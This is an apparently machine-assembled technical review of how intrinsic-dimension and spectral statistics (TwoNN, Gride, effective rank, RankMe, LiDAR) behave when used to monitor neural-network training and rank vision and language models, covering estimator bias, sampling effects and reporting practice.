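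Researchers who estimate intrinsic dimension during training must also decide whether to choose the scale again at each checkpoint, because the plateau may move. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes searching Gride scales from 1 to 4,096 for each model, checkpoint and layer, then choosing a scale in the stable range. This suits each checkpoint individually, but if the chosen scale differs between two checkpoints, part of any change in the estimate may come from the scale. Plotting the estimate at several fixed scales would separate the effect of scale from changes in the representation.

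### Underestimation in high dimensions

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to these estimates. It tests TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeating each test 20 times. Both estimators fell below the true dimension, and the shortfall grew drastically as that dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove it. With the true dimension held at 50, embedding the ball in a space with more coordinates barely changed the estimates.

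The cause is a shortage of points. With 5,000 points in a ball, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre typically lies at about 1% of the radius in two dimensions, 43% in ten and 84% in fifty. In high dimensions, "local" neighbourhoods therefore reach across much of the ball, and most extend beyond its edge, where there are no points. The number of neighbours within distance r then grows more slowly than r to the power d, which lowers the estimate. Keeping neighbourhoods small would require a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension. Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, likewise described all existing estimators as unreliable when points are locally scarce.

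Researchers have known about this bias for years. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* by Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), an earlier paper on Gride, advises treating such estimates as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer's main argument is that these lower bounds do not rise and fall with the true dimension across the layers of a network, as they would need to if they were to be useful for comparing layers.

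### Why layers cannot add dimensions

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation are all Lipschitz. A composition of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so most networks are too.

Such a function cannot raise the pointwise dimension, so a layer can fold or flatten a two-dimensional sheet but cannot make it fill a volume. The function sends every point in a small ball of radius r around an input x to within Lr of the output f(x), so the output ball of radius Lr contains at least as much probability as the input ball. In the definition of dimension, the factor L only adds a constant, ln L, to ln r, whose magnitude grows without limit as r shrinks. The constant therefore has no effect in the limit, and the output's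 dimension is at most the input's.

In image classifiers such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, the TwoNN estimate rises through the early layers before it falls. The true dimension cannot rise, so the estimates do not track it even in relative terms. Schulte and Rügamer considered whether the estimate might rise because the data lie on several separate surfaces, one per type of image. The theorem holds for each surface separately, but the estimate still rose when they computed it for single image classes in ResNet-34.

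Some operations are not Lipschitz, such as rounding values to a fixed grid or sending each input only to the few highest-scoring parts of a network. Standard self-attention, the operation through which each position in a transformer draws on the others, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. These exceptions do little to weaken the result, because inputs are bounded in practice and selective routing still gives a Lipschitz function on each group of inputs that takes the same route.

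The argument has a larger gap when researchers measure only one position in a transformer, such as the last token. The theorem requires each layer's measured vectors to be a function of the measured vectors in the layer before. The image classifiers meet this condition because Schulte and Rügamer used each layer's entire output. But the last token's vector also depends on the vectors of all the earlier tokens, so it can gain new variation from them. Many vision transformers, for example, collect information about the image in one extra vector that starts out identical for every image. Its cloud is at first a single point with dimension zero, and the dimension can rise as soon as information from the image reaches the vector.

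Schulte and Rügamer make a separate argument for language models that avoids this problem. A model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many possible prompts and, at each layer, only countably many possible hidden states. Any countable set of points has dimension zero, so the true intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations is zero at every layer, and a positive estimate must be measuring something else.

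### What the estimates respond to

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and applied Gride to the last token's vectors. The dimension estimates rose in the early layers, as they did in the image classifiers. Over the same layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1. For example, if r₁ and r₂ go from 10 and 11 to 20 and 21, the ratio r₂/r₁ falls from 1.10 to 1.05 and the dimension estimate roughly doubles.

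They then looked for the cause of the growing distances. It could not be the number of coordinates, which is the same in every layer of these models. Average cosine similarity also stayed fairly level, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors' lengths, however, grew in step with the distances. Lengthening every vector by the same factor would leave the distance ratios unchanged, so the expansion must be uneven to affect the estimate.

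The entropy of the covariance spectrum, which is the logarithm of the eigenvalue version of effective rank, matched the dimension estimates best. The two rose and fell across the layers in much the same way in language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates probably reflect how variance spreads over linear directions, which intrinsic dimension was not supposed to depend on.

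If so, someone who already computes effective rank may learn little from adding TwoNN. But the evidence is that the two curves look similar over the layers of about ten networks, and two statistics can agree across layers without agreeing across models. In Arputharaj and colleagues' vision models, the two had opposite correlations with accuracy, which would be odd if they always measured the same thing.

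### Using the estimate as an index during training

The theorem compares successive layers of one fixed network, whereas monitoring a training run involves measuring the same layer at successive checkpoints. The vectors at step 20,000 are computed from the same inputs as those at step 10,000 but with different weights, so they are not a function of the earlier vectors in the way that one layer's output is a function of the previous layer's. The inputs' dimension is an upper limit at both checkpoints, but a rise or fall below that limit during training is consistent with the theorem.

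Under the theory, the result cannot be described as the true number of variables the model uses. For a language model, that number is zero at every checkpoint. For a vision model, it equals the dimension of the inputs whenever the layers are Lipschitz in both directions, meaning that they stretch and shrink distances only by bounded factors. In either case, a perfect estimator would return the same value throughout training and be useless for monitoring.

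An imperfect estimator can still respond to real changes because it works at a finite scale. If 5,000 points are scattered through a sheet of card one metre square and one millimetre thick, neighbours are usually several millimetres apart, so the thickness hardly affects the distances and TwoNN gives about 2. Stretching the thickness a thousandfold turns the sheet into a cube, for which TwoNN gives nearly 3. The stretch is a Lipschitz function and the true dimension is three throughout, but the higher estimate reflects a real change, since a previously negligible direction now matters as much as the others.

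Schulte and Rügamer's results therefore leave room for using the estimate as an empirical index, whose values can be compared with one another but not read as true dimensions. Experiments are needed to establish whether this index tracks ability, and researchers have compared it with accuracy in vision and language models and with grokking (generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data). The bias still distorts these comparisons. The shortfall grows with dimension, so an increase at the high end will look smaller than an equal increase at the low end. The obvious control is to compute effective rank on the same vectors and check whether the dimension estimate adds any information about ability.

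### Local and global neighbourhoods in language models

In language models, a change of scale can reverse a comparison of dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, using Gride to estimate the dimension of vectors for nouns and for prepositions in Wikipedia text. Nouns had a higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

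To isolate the effect, they built eleven sets of 10,000 passages, each passage ending in a noun. One set used the same noun in every passage, another used a different noun in each, and the other nine used intermediate numbers of distinct nouns. They ran Gride at six scales. At scale k, Gride compares each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with its distance to neighbour k/2.

The results depended on whether k was larger or smaller than the number of passages per noun, m. Vectors for the same word tend to cluster together. If k is less than m, both neighbours can belong to the same cluster, and the estimate describes how one word's vector varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. Once k reaches 2m, both neighbours must come from other words, and the estimate describes how different words are arranged, which they call the global regime. Between these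 values the estimate mixes the two. For N passages and n different nouns, the change begins at

n = N/k

With 10,000 passages, that is 625 nouns at a scale of 16 and about 20 at a scale of 512. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the observed change in all eight models tested, which had 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The maximum-likelihood estimator produced the same pattern.

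Using more nouns lowered the estimate in the local regime but raised it in the global regime, by progressively smaller amounts. This helps explain the reversal for nouns and prepositions, which the researchers measured at a scale of 128. Ten thousand passages spread over 43 prepositions gives about 230 per word, enough to keep most neighbourhoods local, while 2,600 nouns leaves about four per word. The original comparison therefore compared the contexts of single prepositions with the arrangement of the whole noun vocabulary.

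Comparing estimates from different studies therefore requires knowing the scale, the number of passages and the mix of final words. TwoNN stays in the local regime for any word that ends at least three passages, so it can measure something different from Gride at scale 128, even on the same vectors. In ordinary text, common words end many passages and rare words only a few, so one scale can be local for some points and global for others.

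Some findings held across scales. The estimate peaked in the middle layers in both regimes, which suggests the peak is a real feature of the models. A second, sharper peak near the final layers appeared only in sets close to the changeover between regimes, and Osman and colleagues attribute it to that change.

The second peak appears because vectors for the same word cluster less tightly in the last layers. In the most varied sets, the share of a vector's nearest neighbours that came from the same word fell from almost 100% to between 20% and 40%. If clustering at a given layer also changed during training, the estimate could jump between checkpoints even with the passages and the scale held fixed. Computing the share of same-word neighbours needs no labels, so a researcher could track it at every checkpoint to see whether a jump in the estimate coincides with a change in clustering.

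## How samples, layers and prompts change the reading

A spectral statistic of the same model can change severalfold depending on how many inputs the researcher uses, which vectors they collect, and how they process those vectors.

### Too few inputs

The vectors for N inputs span at most N directions, or N − 1 after centring. The effective rank of 200 vectors therefore cannot exceed 200, however many directions the model uses.

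The participation ratio shows how the bias arises, because you can compute it from the dot products between inputs without finding any eigenvalues:

PR = (Σᵢ xᵢ·xᵢ)² / Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)²

Suppose the vectors come from a Gaussian cloud that spreads evenly over d coordinates, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each. The true participation ratio is d, but the sample gives less:

1. Each vector has a squared length of about d, so the numerator is about N²d².
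2. Two different vectors have a squared dot product of about d on average. There are about N² such pairs, which add N²d to the denominator.
3. Each vector also pairs with itself, and its squared dot product with itself is about d². These N pairs add Nd².
4. The result is N²d²/(N²d + Nd²) = dN/(d + N).

With 200 inputs, a model of width 2,560 gives about 186 and one of width 4,096 gives about 191, so a true 60% difference almost disappears. With 10,000 inputs, the wider model gives about 2,900, and the eigenvalue version of effective rank gives about 3,300, both still well below 4,096.

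Real representations are less evenly spread, which makes the bias smaller. Chun and colleagues derived a more general rule. For a network in which the researcher can read every unit, it becomes

1/(measured PR) ≈ 1/N + 1/(true PR)

The rule assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and that both numbers are large. It gives these values:

| True participation ratio | 50 inputs | 200 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
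|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 200 | 40 | 100 | 196 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 182 | 1,667 |

If the number of inputs, N, is fixed, a higher true value still gives a higher measured value, so a small sample can show whether the ratio rose or fell during training, but it badly understates the change. With 50 inputs, an increase from 200 to 2,000 appears as a rise from 40 to 49, which random error could easily hide.

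Li and colleagues say that their spectral statistics need roughly 10,000 samples, and they used 15,000 passages. Billa's seven diagnostic sets for Pythia contain between 16 and 200 prompts each. Billa warns that the small sets give noisier estimates. Those estimates are also biased low, and averaging over repeated small samples would not remove that bias. The axes of Billa's Pythia plots run to 400, which suggests that each prompt supplied several token vectors, but Billa does not say which tokens were used.

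### Correcting the bias

The problem comes from pairing each input with itself. These pairs make up 95% of the denominator in the Gaussian example with 200 inputs and 4,096 coordinates. Chun and colleagues' estimator averages only over pairs of different inputs. The numerator then averages d² and the denominator d, so the ratio is d, the correct value.

The full estimator also has to account for centring, because the mean comes from the same small sample. It does this by averaging over sets of three and four different inputs, so it needs at least four inputs. A slight bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased. In tests on artificial data with a true dimension of 50, the estimator recovered that value over a wide range of sample sizes.

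Chun and colleagues also tested the correction on Llama 3, using the last-token vectors of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they kept only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low at every layer. It still followed the overall rise and fall across layers but missed finer features that the corrected ratio showed. The correction does not apply directly to effective rank, whose formula contains logarithms.

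Noise can push the participation ratio the other way. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) represents each token by its average vector over many contexts. The error left in each average is spread roughly evenly over all directions, which makes the cloud of vectors look rounder than it is. The variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. It also tends to be larger in better models, whose vectors depend more on context, so an uncorrected comparison could favour them. The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between them. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they tend to cancel.

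Splitting the sample in half is also a simple check when no correction is available. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) applied this check to gradients, which measure how a change in each coordinate would affect an output, rather than to hidden states. With 200 text prefixes, the 128 leading directions were not stable between the two halves. The paper therefore calls its counts "sample effective ranks" and does not treat them as properties of the models.

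### Layers and very large activations

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured one unchanged model, Qwen3-0.6B, in several ways. The model has 28 layers and 1,024 coordinates per vector. The sample was every token in 256 passages, about 31,000 vectors.

| Layer and treatment | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | RankMe, uncentred | RankMe, centred | Variance in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
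| Layer 14, raw | 1.06 | 120 | 121 | 99.5% |
| Last layer, raw | 193 | 771 | 823 | 13.4% |
| Layer 14, equal lengths | 309 | 718 | 782 | 5.8% |
| Last layer, equal lengths | 192 | 765 | 818 | 13.1% |

In the raw data, layer 14 appears to use a single direction. Wang attributes this to massive activations, which are values on a few tokens that can be thousands of times larger than usual. These values dominate the variance and bring effective rank so close to its minimum of 1 that it could not show a further collapse. RankMe uses singular values, so it is less sensitive to one dominant direction and can still fall.

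Scaling every token's vector to the same length raises layer 14's effective rank from 1.06 to 309, moving it from below the last layer's to above it. RankMe puts the two layers in the opposite order to effective rank, both before and after scaling. Scaling hardly affects the last layer because Wang took those vectors after the model's final normalisation step. A study that took them before that step could get quite different values.

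Where in a layer the measurement is taken matters too. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) measured the feed-forward part of GPT-2's layers, which processes each token separately. Throughout training, the participation ratio was higher just after this part's nonlinear function than just before it. Vision models trained without labels present a similar choice between the output of the main network and that of a small extra network, the projector. RankMe was originally computed on the projector's output, but Arputharaj and colleagues point out that developers usually discard the projector before releasing a model.

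Li and colleagues found the same sequence of contraction, expansion and contraction in intermediate layers as in the last one. This supports using the last layer to follow that broad pattern, but it doesn't support comparing values from different layers.

### Last token, all tokens or one prompt at a time

Researchers build the matrix of vectors in three main ways. Li and colleagues take the last token of each passage. Wang pools all tokens from all passages. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate spectrum for each prompt's tokens and averages the results.

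Dimensionality can peak or dip in the middle layers depending on whether it is measured on last tokens or within a prompt. In Chun and colleagues' last-token measurements of Llama 3, it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. In Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' within-prompt measurements of Llama 3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum dropped to 0.02 bits in the middle layers, so almost all the spectrum's weight was in one direction. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a within-prompt dip.

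The first token causes most of this valley. Let c be its squared length divided by the total squared length of all the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the top direction's share of the uncentred spectrum is at least

(c + α)/(c + 1)

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. If c is 100, the share is at least 99% even when α is 0. To test the explanation, they blocked the computation that enlarges the first token in Llama 3 8B, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

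The enlarged first token appears during training, so it affects monitoring. In Pythia 410M and 6.9B, it emerged at around step 1,000, together with the drop in entropy. Someone tracking within-prompt entropy would see a large compression that came mainly from one token. Last-token measurements avoid this problem if the prompts are longer than one token.

Pooling tokens gives many more vectors, but they are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Wang's 31,000 vectors come from 256 passages and probably contain less information than 31,000 vectors from separate passages would.

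### Prompt text and length

Some texts produce a much higher RankMe than others. In Billa's test of seven diagnostic sets, random held-out passages from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, had the highest RankMe and arithmetic prompts had the lowest. Both sets contained 200 prompts, so the number of prompts does not explain the gap. All seven sets ranked in the same order in the 160M and 410M models. Changing the prompts between checkpoints could therefore look like a change in the model.

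Length affects the reading because later tokens have more context to draw on. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B at token positions from 1 to 1,024. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, and it did so later in deeper layers. The paper estimated entropy with a trained network instead of from the spectrum, so the size of the effect may not carry over to effective rank.

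Li and colleagues used passages of up to 512 tokens. In an appendix, they varied the number and length of the passages for OLMo-2 1B, and the source of the text for OLMo-2 1B and for Pythia models from 1 to 12 billion parameters. The three phases appeared each time, so they are unlikely to be a product of one particular set of passages. But these checks concern the shape of the curve, and its values still can't be treated as interchangeable with those from other prompts.

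### Centring and numerical precision

Centring changed the last layer's RankMe by only about 7% in Wang's unmodified model, but it can reverse a trend. Wang trained three copies of the model normally for 300 steps, then for another 600 at 15 times the learning rate, which damaged them. Centred RankMe fell in all three, by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4. Uncentred RankMe rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in two of them and fell by 1.5 in the third.

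The uncentred spectrum also depends on how far the cloud of representations is from the origin. So if the cloud moves towards the origin while contracting, uncentred RankMe can rise as centred RankMe falls. Average cosine similarity fell in the damaged models, which fits this explanation.

"Centred" is also ambiguous. Some researchers subtract each input's average over the coordinates instead of each coordinate's average over the inputs. Chun and colleagues show that this generally gives a different dimensionality.

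Fewer studies have examined numerical precision. Many language models run in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers, so a coordinate near 180, like XLNet's rogue dimension, could be off by up to 0.5. That error is not much less than the typical spread of the other coordinates in that layer.

Precision also matters when summing the covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues depend on the squares of the activations' singular values, so a 10,000-fold range in singular values becomes a 100-million-fold range in eigenvalues, more than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. Wang kept the activations in bfloat16 but computed the sums in 64-bit arithmetic. This protects the small eigenvalues from further error but cannot restore digits already lost in the activations. Wang does not report how the results would differ at other precisions.

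### Spacing of checkpoints

Checkpoints that are too far apart can hide a change. In Billa's Pythia test, RankMe fell by 50–75% between step 0 and steps 64 to 128. The drop is visible because Pythia's early checkpoints are close together, with the step number roughly doubling from one to the next up to step 512. From step 1,000 they are 1,000 steps apart, so an equally brief change later in training could fall between two of them.

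Uneven checkpoint spacing also complicates estimates of lead time. A lead of one checkpoint is 256 steps between steps 256 and 512, but 1,000 steps later in training. Billa interpolated between checkpoints to correct for this, then repeated the analysis on only the evenly spaced checkpoints and reached the same conclusions. Interpolation puts the measurements on a common scale but cannot recover what happened between checkpoints.

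### Cost per checkpoint

Running the model takes far more computation than computing the spectrum. For N vectors of width d, the number of operations needed to compute the covariance matrix grows with N × d², as Arputharaj and colleagues note. For 15,000 last-token vectors of width 4,096, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ operations. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 passages of 512 tokens takes about 10¹⁷, or 200,000 times as many. Chun and colleagues' correction requires the same order of computation as the ordinary participation ratio, so it adds little.

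The reported times are modest for small models:

| Model | Approximate time per checkpoint | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Billa's 405,000-parameter network | 1 second | RTX 3090 Ti |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Wang) | 7 seconds | RTX 4090-class card |
| Pythia 160M and 410M, seven prompt sets (Billa) | 1.5 minutes | RTX 3090 Ti |
| Pythia 2.8B, seven prompt sets (Billa) | 14 minutes | RTX 3090 Ti |

The Pythia times are averages from Billa's total computing budget. Frequent measurement can still take up much of a short run. Wang measured every 10 steps, which took about 7 minutes of each 600-step run of 9 to 13 minutes. The pass through the model used for measurement can provide the loss on the measured text with almost no extra computation.

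### What a study needs to report

Two studies' values are comparable only if the measurements match, or if someone can recompute one study's statistic in the other's way. That requires the following details:

- The exact formula, including whether it uses singular values or eigenvalues, the fitting range for a decay exponent, and any bias correction.
- The number of passages, the number of vectors and the model's width, along with the result from half the sample.
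- The layer, the point within it, and whether the vectors come from before or after the final normalisation.
- Which tokens supply the vectors, whether they include the first token, and whether the spectrum covers all the passages together or one at a time.
- The passages themselves, their length in tokens, and confirmation that they stayed the same at every checkpoint.
- Any centring or rescaling, and whether it applies to each coordinate or to each vector.
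- The numerical precision of the activations and of the sums.
- The training step of every checkpoint, so that readers can see the gap on either side of a reported change.
- The loss on the same passages at the same checkpoints.

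## Ranking finished vision models without labels

Several geometric statistics correlate with accuracy among finished vision models, but the strength and sometimes the sign of the correlation depend on which models are compared. In the largest study, of 260 models, low intrinsic dimension was the best overall indicator of high accuracy. RankMe was a good indicator mainly among models of the same architecture.

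### Self-supervised models and collapse

Much of this research concerns self-supervised vision models, which learn from images without labels. In a typical method, the network receives two altered copies of one photograph, for example cropped or recoloured differently, and training pulls their vectors together. A network could achieve this by giving every image the same vector, which would be useless. Training methods therefore include a way to discourage this, such as pushing the vectors of different photographs apart, but the vectors may still collapse onto a few directions.

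The loss is a strong label-free baseline for language models but a poor one for many self-supervised vision models, because their loss curves show little about how training is going (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *LiDAR*). Developers usually rely on a linear probe instead. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its vectors using labelled images, and record the classifier's accuracy on new images.

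### Early results on intrinsic dimension and the decay exponent

Researchers first noticed that image representations seem to occupy few dimensions. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated that a ResNet's 512-coordinate vectors have an intrinsic dimension of 19. When a second network compressed the vectors to 19 coordinates, accuracy on 100 classes of photographs fell only from 83.4% to 77.0%.

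In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found that among image classifiers trained with labels, those with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer were more accurate on test images. The pattern was absent from untrained networks and from networks trained on randomly assigned labels, which have nothing general to learn. It was also absent when they measured dimension with linear methods. This last result seems at odds with Schulte and Rügamer's later finding that the entropy of the spectrum, a linear measure, rises and falls with intrinsic dimension across layers.

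In 2022 Agrawal and colleagues proposed alpha-ReQ for self-supervised models. Their rule was to prefer the model whose decay exponent is closest to 1.

### RankMe as a way to choose training settings

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 models trained with five self-supervised methods and varied learning rates, loss weights and other settings. All used a ResNet-50 as the main network and trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Within each method, models with a higher RankMe generally had higher probe accuracy, on ImageNet and on other datasets. Exceptions included some poor models that had full rank. On a dataset of car photographs, the most accurate model trained with the VICReg method did not have the highest rank.

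RankMe is computed on the projector's output but used to predict the accuracy of the main network's output. Two observations support this use. Accuracy on the two outputs almost always rose together, and a model's rank on ImageNet predicted its rank on other datasets, with correlations above 0.99.

To choose a training setting with RankMe, a developer trains several models that differ in that setting and keeps the one with the highest RankMe. On the main network's output, accuracy was on average less than half a percentage point lower than when labelled ImageNet images were used to choose.

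Alpha-ReQ was less dependable. Among VICReg models trained with different learning rates, selecting by alpha-ReQ gave one that scored 36.2% on the projector's output, while selecting by RankMe or with labelled images gave 59.7%. Garrido and colleagues caution that projector outputs do not follow the power law that alpha-ReQ assumes. On datasets other than ImageNet, alpha-ReQ did slightly better than RankMe on those outputs, though its worst results were worse than RankMe's.

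### LiDAR

Thilak and colleagues objected that a high rank can come from variation unrelated to the content of the images. Multiplying the vectors by a suitable matrix can produce almost any spectrum, and even a random network can have a high effective rank.

Their alternative, LiDAR, separates two kinds of variation. They take many images, make several altered copies of each, and compute two covariance matrices. Σ_b describes how the average vectors of different images vary, and Σ_w describes how copies of the same image vary, with a small constant added to its diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank, from eigenvalues, of

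Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

Suppose a cloud has two directions, each with a variance of 4. In the first, 3.6 of the variance is between images and 0.4 is between copies of the same image, and in the second these amounts are reversed. The ordinary effective rank is 2. LiDAR uses the ratios of between-image to within-image variance, 9 and 0.11, and gives 1.07, because only the first direction distinguishes images reliably.

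Thilak and colleagues compared the statistics using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that a statistic puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A τ of 0.82 means about 91% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.22 means about 61% are.

| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
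| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

I-JEPA and data2vec each train two linked copies of the network. The LiDAR figures are for the copy that training adjusts directly, and the other copy gave 0.68 and 0.52.

Selecting a model by RankMe could give much lower accuracy than the best model available. The best I-JEPA model in this test had a probe accuracy of 70.6%, but the one with the highest RankMe reached only 56.8%. The model with the highest LiDAR reached 67.9%, as did the one with the highest RankMe when the researchers computed RankMe on altered images. This suggests that part of LiDAR's advantage comes from the inputs rather than the formula. When the researchers drew all of I-JEPA's settings at random instead of varying one at a time, RankMe on altered images had the highest τ, at 0.90.

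For models trained with VICReg, LiDAR worked when computed on the main network's output, but it could correlate negatively with accuracy when computed on the output of a large projector. LiDAR scores also depend on how each training method alters its images, so scores from different methods are hard to compare.

### The comparison of 260 models

Choosing a model from a public repository is harder than the problem Garrido and colleagues faced, because the candidates differ in architecture, width and training method, and their projectors are usually unavailable. Arputharaj and colleagues studied this case with 260 models, of which 209 were trained with labels, 32 with self-supervision, and 19 with both. They computed each statistic on the main network's final output.

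They measured accuracy on six datasets with both a linear probe, fitted by least squares, and a nearest-neighbour probe, which gives each test image the label of the most similar training image.

Many of the models are closely related. More than a dozen, for instance, are ResNet-50s trained with different recipes, so treating them as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence. Arputharaj and colleagues grouped models that shared a base architecture, width and type of training. They resampled whole groups 1,000 times to see how much each correlation varied, and corrected for the number of correlations they tested.

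The table gives Spearman correlations between the models' ranking by each statistic and their ranking by linear-probe accuracy. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Stable rank (NE-Sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60* | 0.24* | −0.14 | 0.23* |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63* | 0.22* | −0.05 | 0.10 |
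| Food-101 | −0.37* | 0.38* | −0.10 | 0.41* |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76* | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.41* |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18* | 0.46* | 0.01 | 0.30* |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21* | 0.42* | −0.55* | −0.26* |

Intrinsic dimension was the only statistic that correlated significantly with accuracy on all six datasets, although RankMe's correlation was stronger on scenes and satellite images. On one dataset, intrinsic dimension had a correlation of −0.60 with accuracy. If both follow bell curves, the model with the lower intrinsic dimension is more accurate in about 71% of randomly chosen pairs. RankMe's correlation of 0.24 on the same dataset corresponds to 58%. Most of the models had trained on ImageNet, so the results for that dataset are less informative.

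The correlation with low intrinsic dimension remained significant on every dataset except Places-365 after Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters. This control matters because a low intrinsic dimension might simply be a sign of a larger model.

Changing the probe left the results for intrinsic dimension about the same and raised RankMe's correlations to between 0.31 and 0.56. The condition number, which had correlated with linear-probe accuracy on four datasets, lost most of its correlation. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the earlier correlation to the least-squares calculation, which is sensitive to the condition number.

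The results also count against the alpha-ReQ rule. Among models with an exponent below 1, accuracy on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365 fell as the exponent rose towards 1, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

### How pooling hides a correlation

RankMe correlated much more strongly with accuracy when Arputharaj and colleagues compared models only within the same architecture family. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.90 in each of the four families, compared with 0.24 for all models together.

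An invented example shows how this can happen. Families A and B each contain three models, and within each family accuracy rises with RankMe.

| Model | RankMe | Accuracy, case 1 | Accuracy, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 300 | 80% | 80% |
| A2 | 400 | 82% | 82% |
| A3 | 500 | 84% | 84% |
| B1 | 900 | 79% | 70% |
| B2 | 1,000 | 81% | 72% |
| B3 | 1,100 | 83% | 74% |

The Spearman correlation within each family is 1 in both cases. Pooling all six models lowers it to 0.20 in case 1, where the families are about equally accurate but family B has much higher RankMe values. In case 2, where family B is also less accurate, the pooled correlation is −0.54, a reversal called Simpson's paradox.

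On real texture photographs, the sign of RankMe's correlation with accuracy depended on the models and the probe. With a linear probe, the correlation was −0.40 over all models, but +0.61 among ConvNeXTs and +0.45 among vision transformers. Pooling different architectures only partly explains the negative overall correlation, because the correlation among ResNets alone was −0.69. With a nearest-neighbour probe, it was +0.68 for the same ResNets and +0.53 overall.

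### What dividing by width removes

The four families contain models of many widths, and RankMe tends to be higher in wider networks, so width could explain RankMe's success within families. Comparing models of similar width helps test this, and Arputharaj and colleagues also sorted the models into four bands by width. The table below counts the significant linear-probe correlations in the expected direction, positive for RankMe and negative for intrinsic dimension.

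| Models compared | RankMe | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Within an architecture family | 23 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Within a band of widths | 3 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Trained with labels | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Self-supervised | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

RankMe's correlation largely disappears among models of similar width. The width bands contain about as many models as the families, so too little data probably doesn't explain the drop. But each band mixes architectures, and pooling them could be hiding a real relationship within the bands too. A better test would compare models that share both an architecture and a width.

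Dividing RankMe by width has a similar effect. Suppose three models from one family have widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048, RankMe values of 400, 720 and 1,300, and accuracies of 74%, 78% and 81%. RankMe ranks them correctly, but dividing by width gives 0.78, 0.70 and 0.63, which reverses the ranking. Width alone also gives the correct ranking, and it is listed in a model's published description. In the real comparison, the divided version had a significant positive correlation in only one of the 24 within-family cases and a significant negative one in eight.

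Effective rank may still matter. Wider networks might be more accurate partly because they use more directions, in which case dividing effective rank by width removes a real cause of accuracy. Among self-supervised models, though, division improved the correlation on some datasets, raising it from 0.23 to 0.61 on CIFAR-100.

### Training with and without labels

Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for self-supervised models, but among the 32 in this comparison it was significant on only two datasets. They had measured projector outputs and advised comparing only models trained by the same method, whereas these 32 came from several methods and architectures. The result is therefore not a failed replication of theirs.

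Other statistics worked better for self-supervised models. Stable rank had significant positive correlations on all six datasets, from 0.37 to 0.89. Self-Cluster, which measures how tightly the vectors bunch together compared with random points on a sphere, had correlations between −0.63 and −0.91 on five datasets. Among models trained with labels, its correlation was not significant on any dataset. One likely reason is that many self-supervised methods spread the vectors out to prevent collapse, while training with labels does not encourage this. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 32 models.

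### From finished models to a single training run

Finished models differ in architecture, width, training data and method, which normally stay fixed during a training run. If these differences produce the correlation between a statistic and accuracy, there is no reason to expect it across checkpoints of one model.

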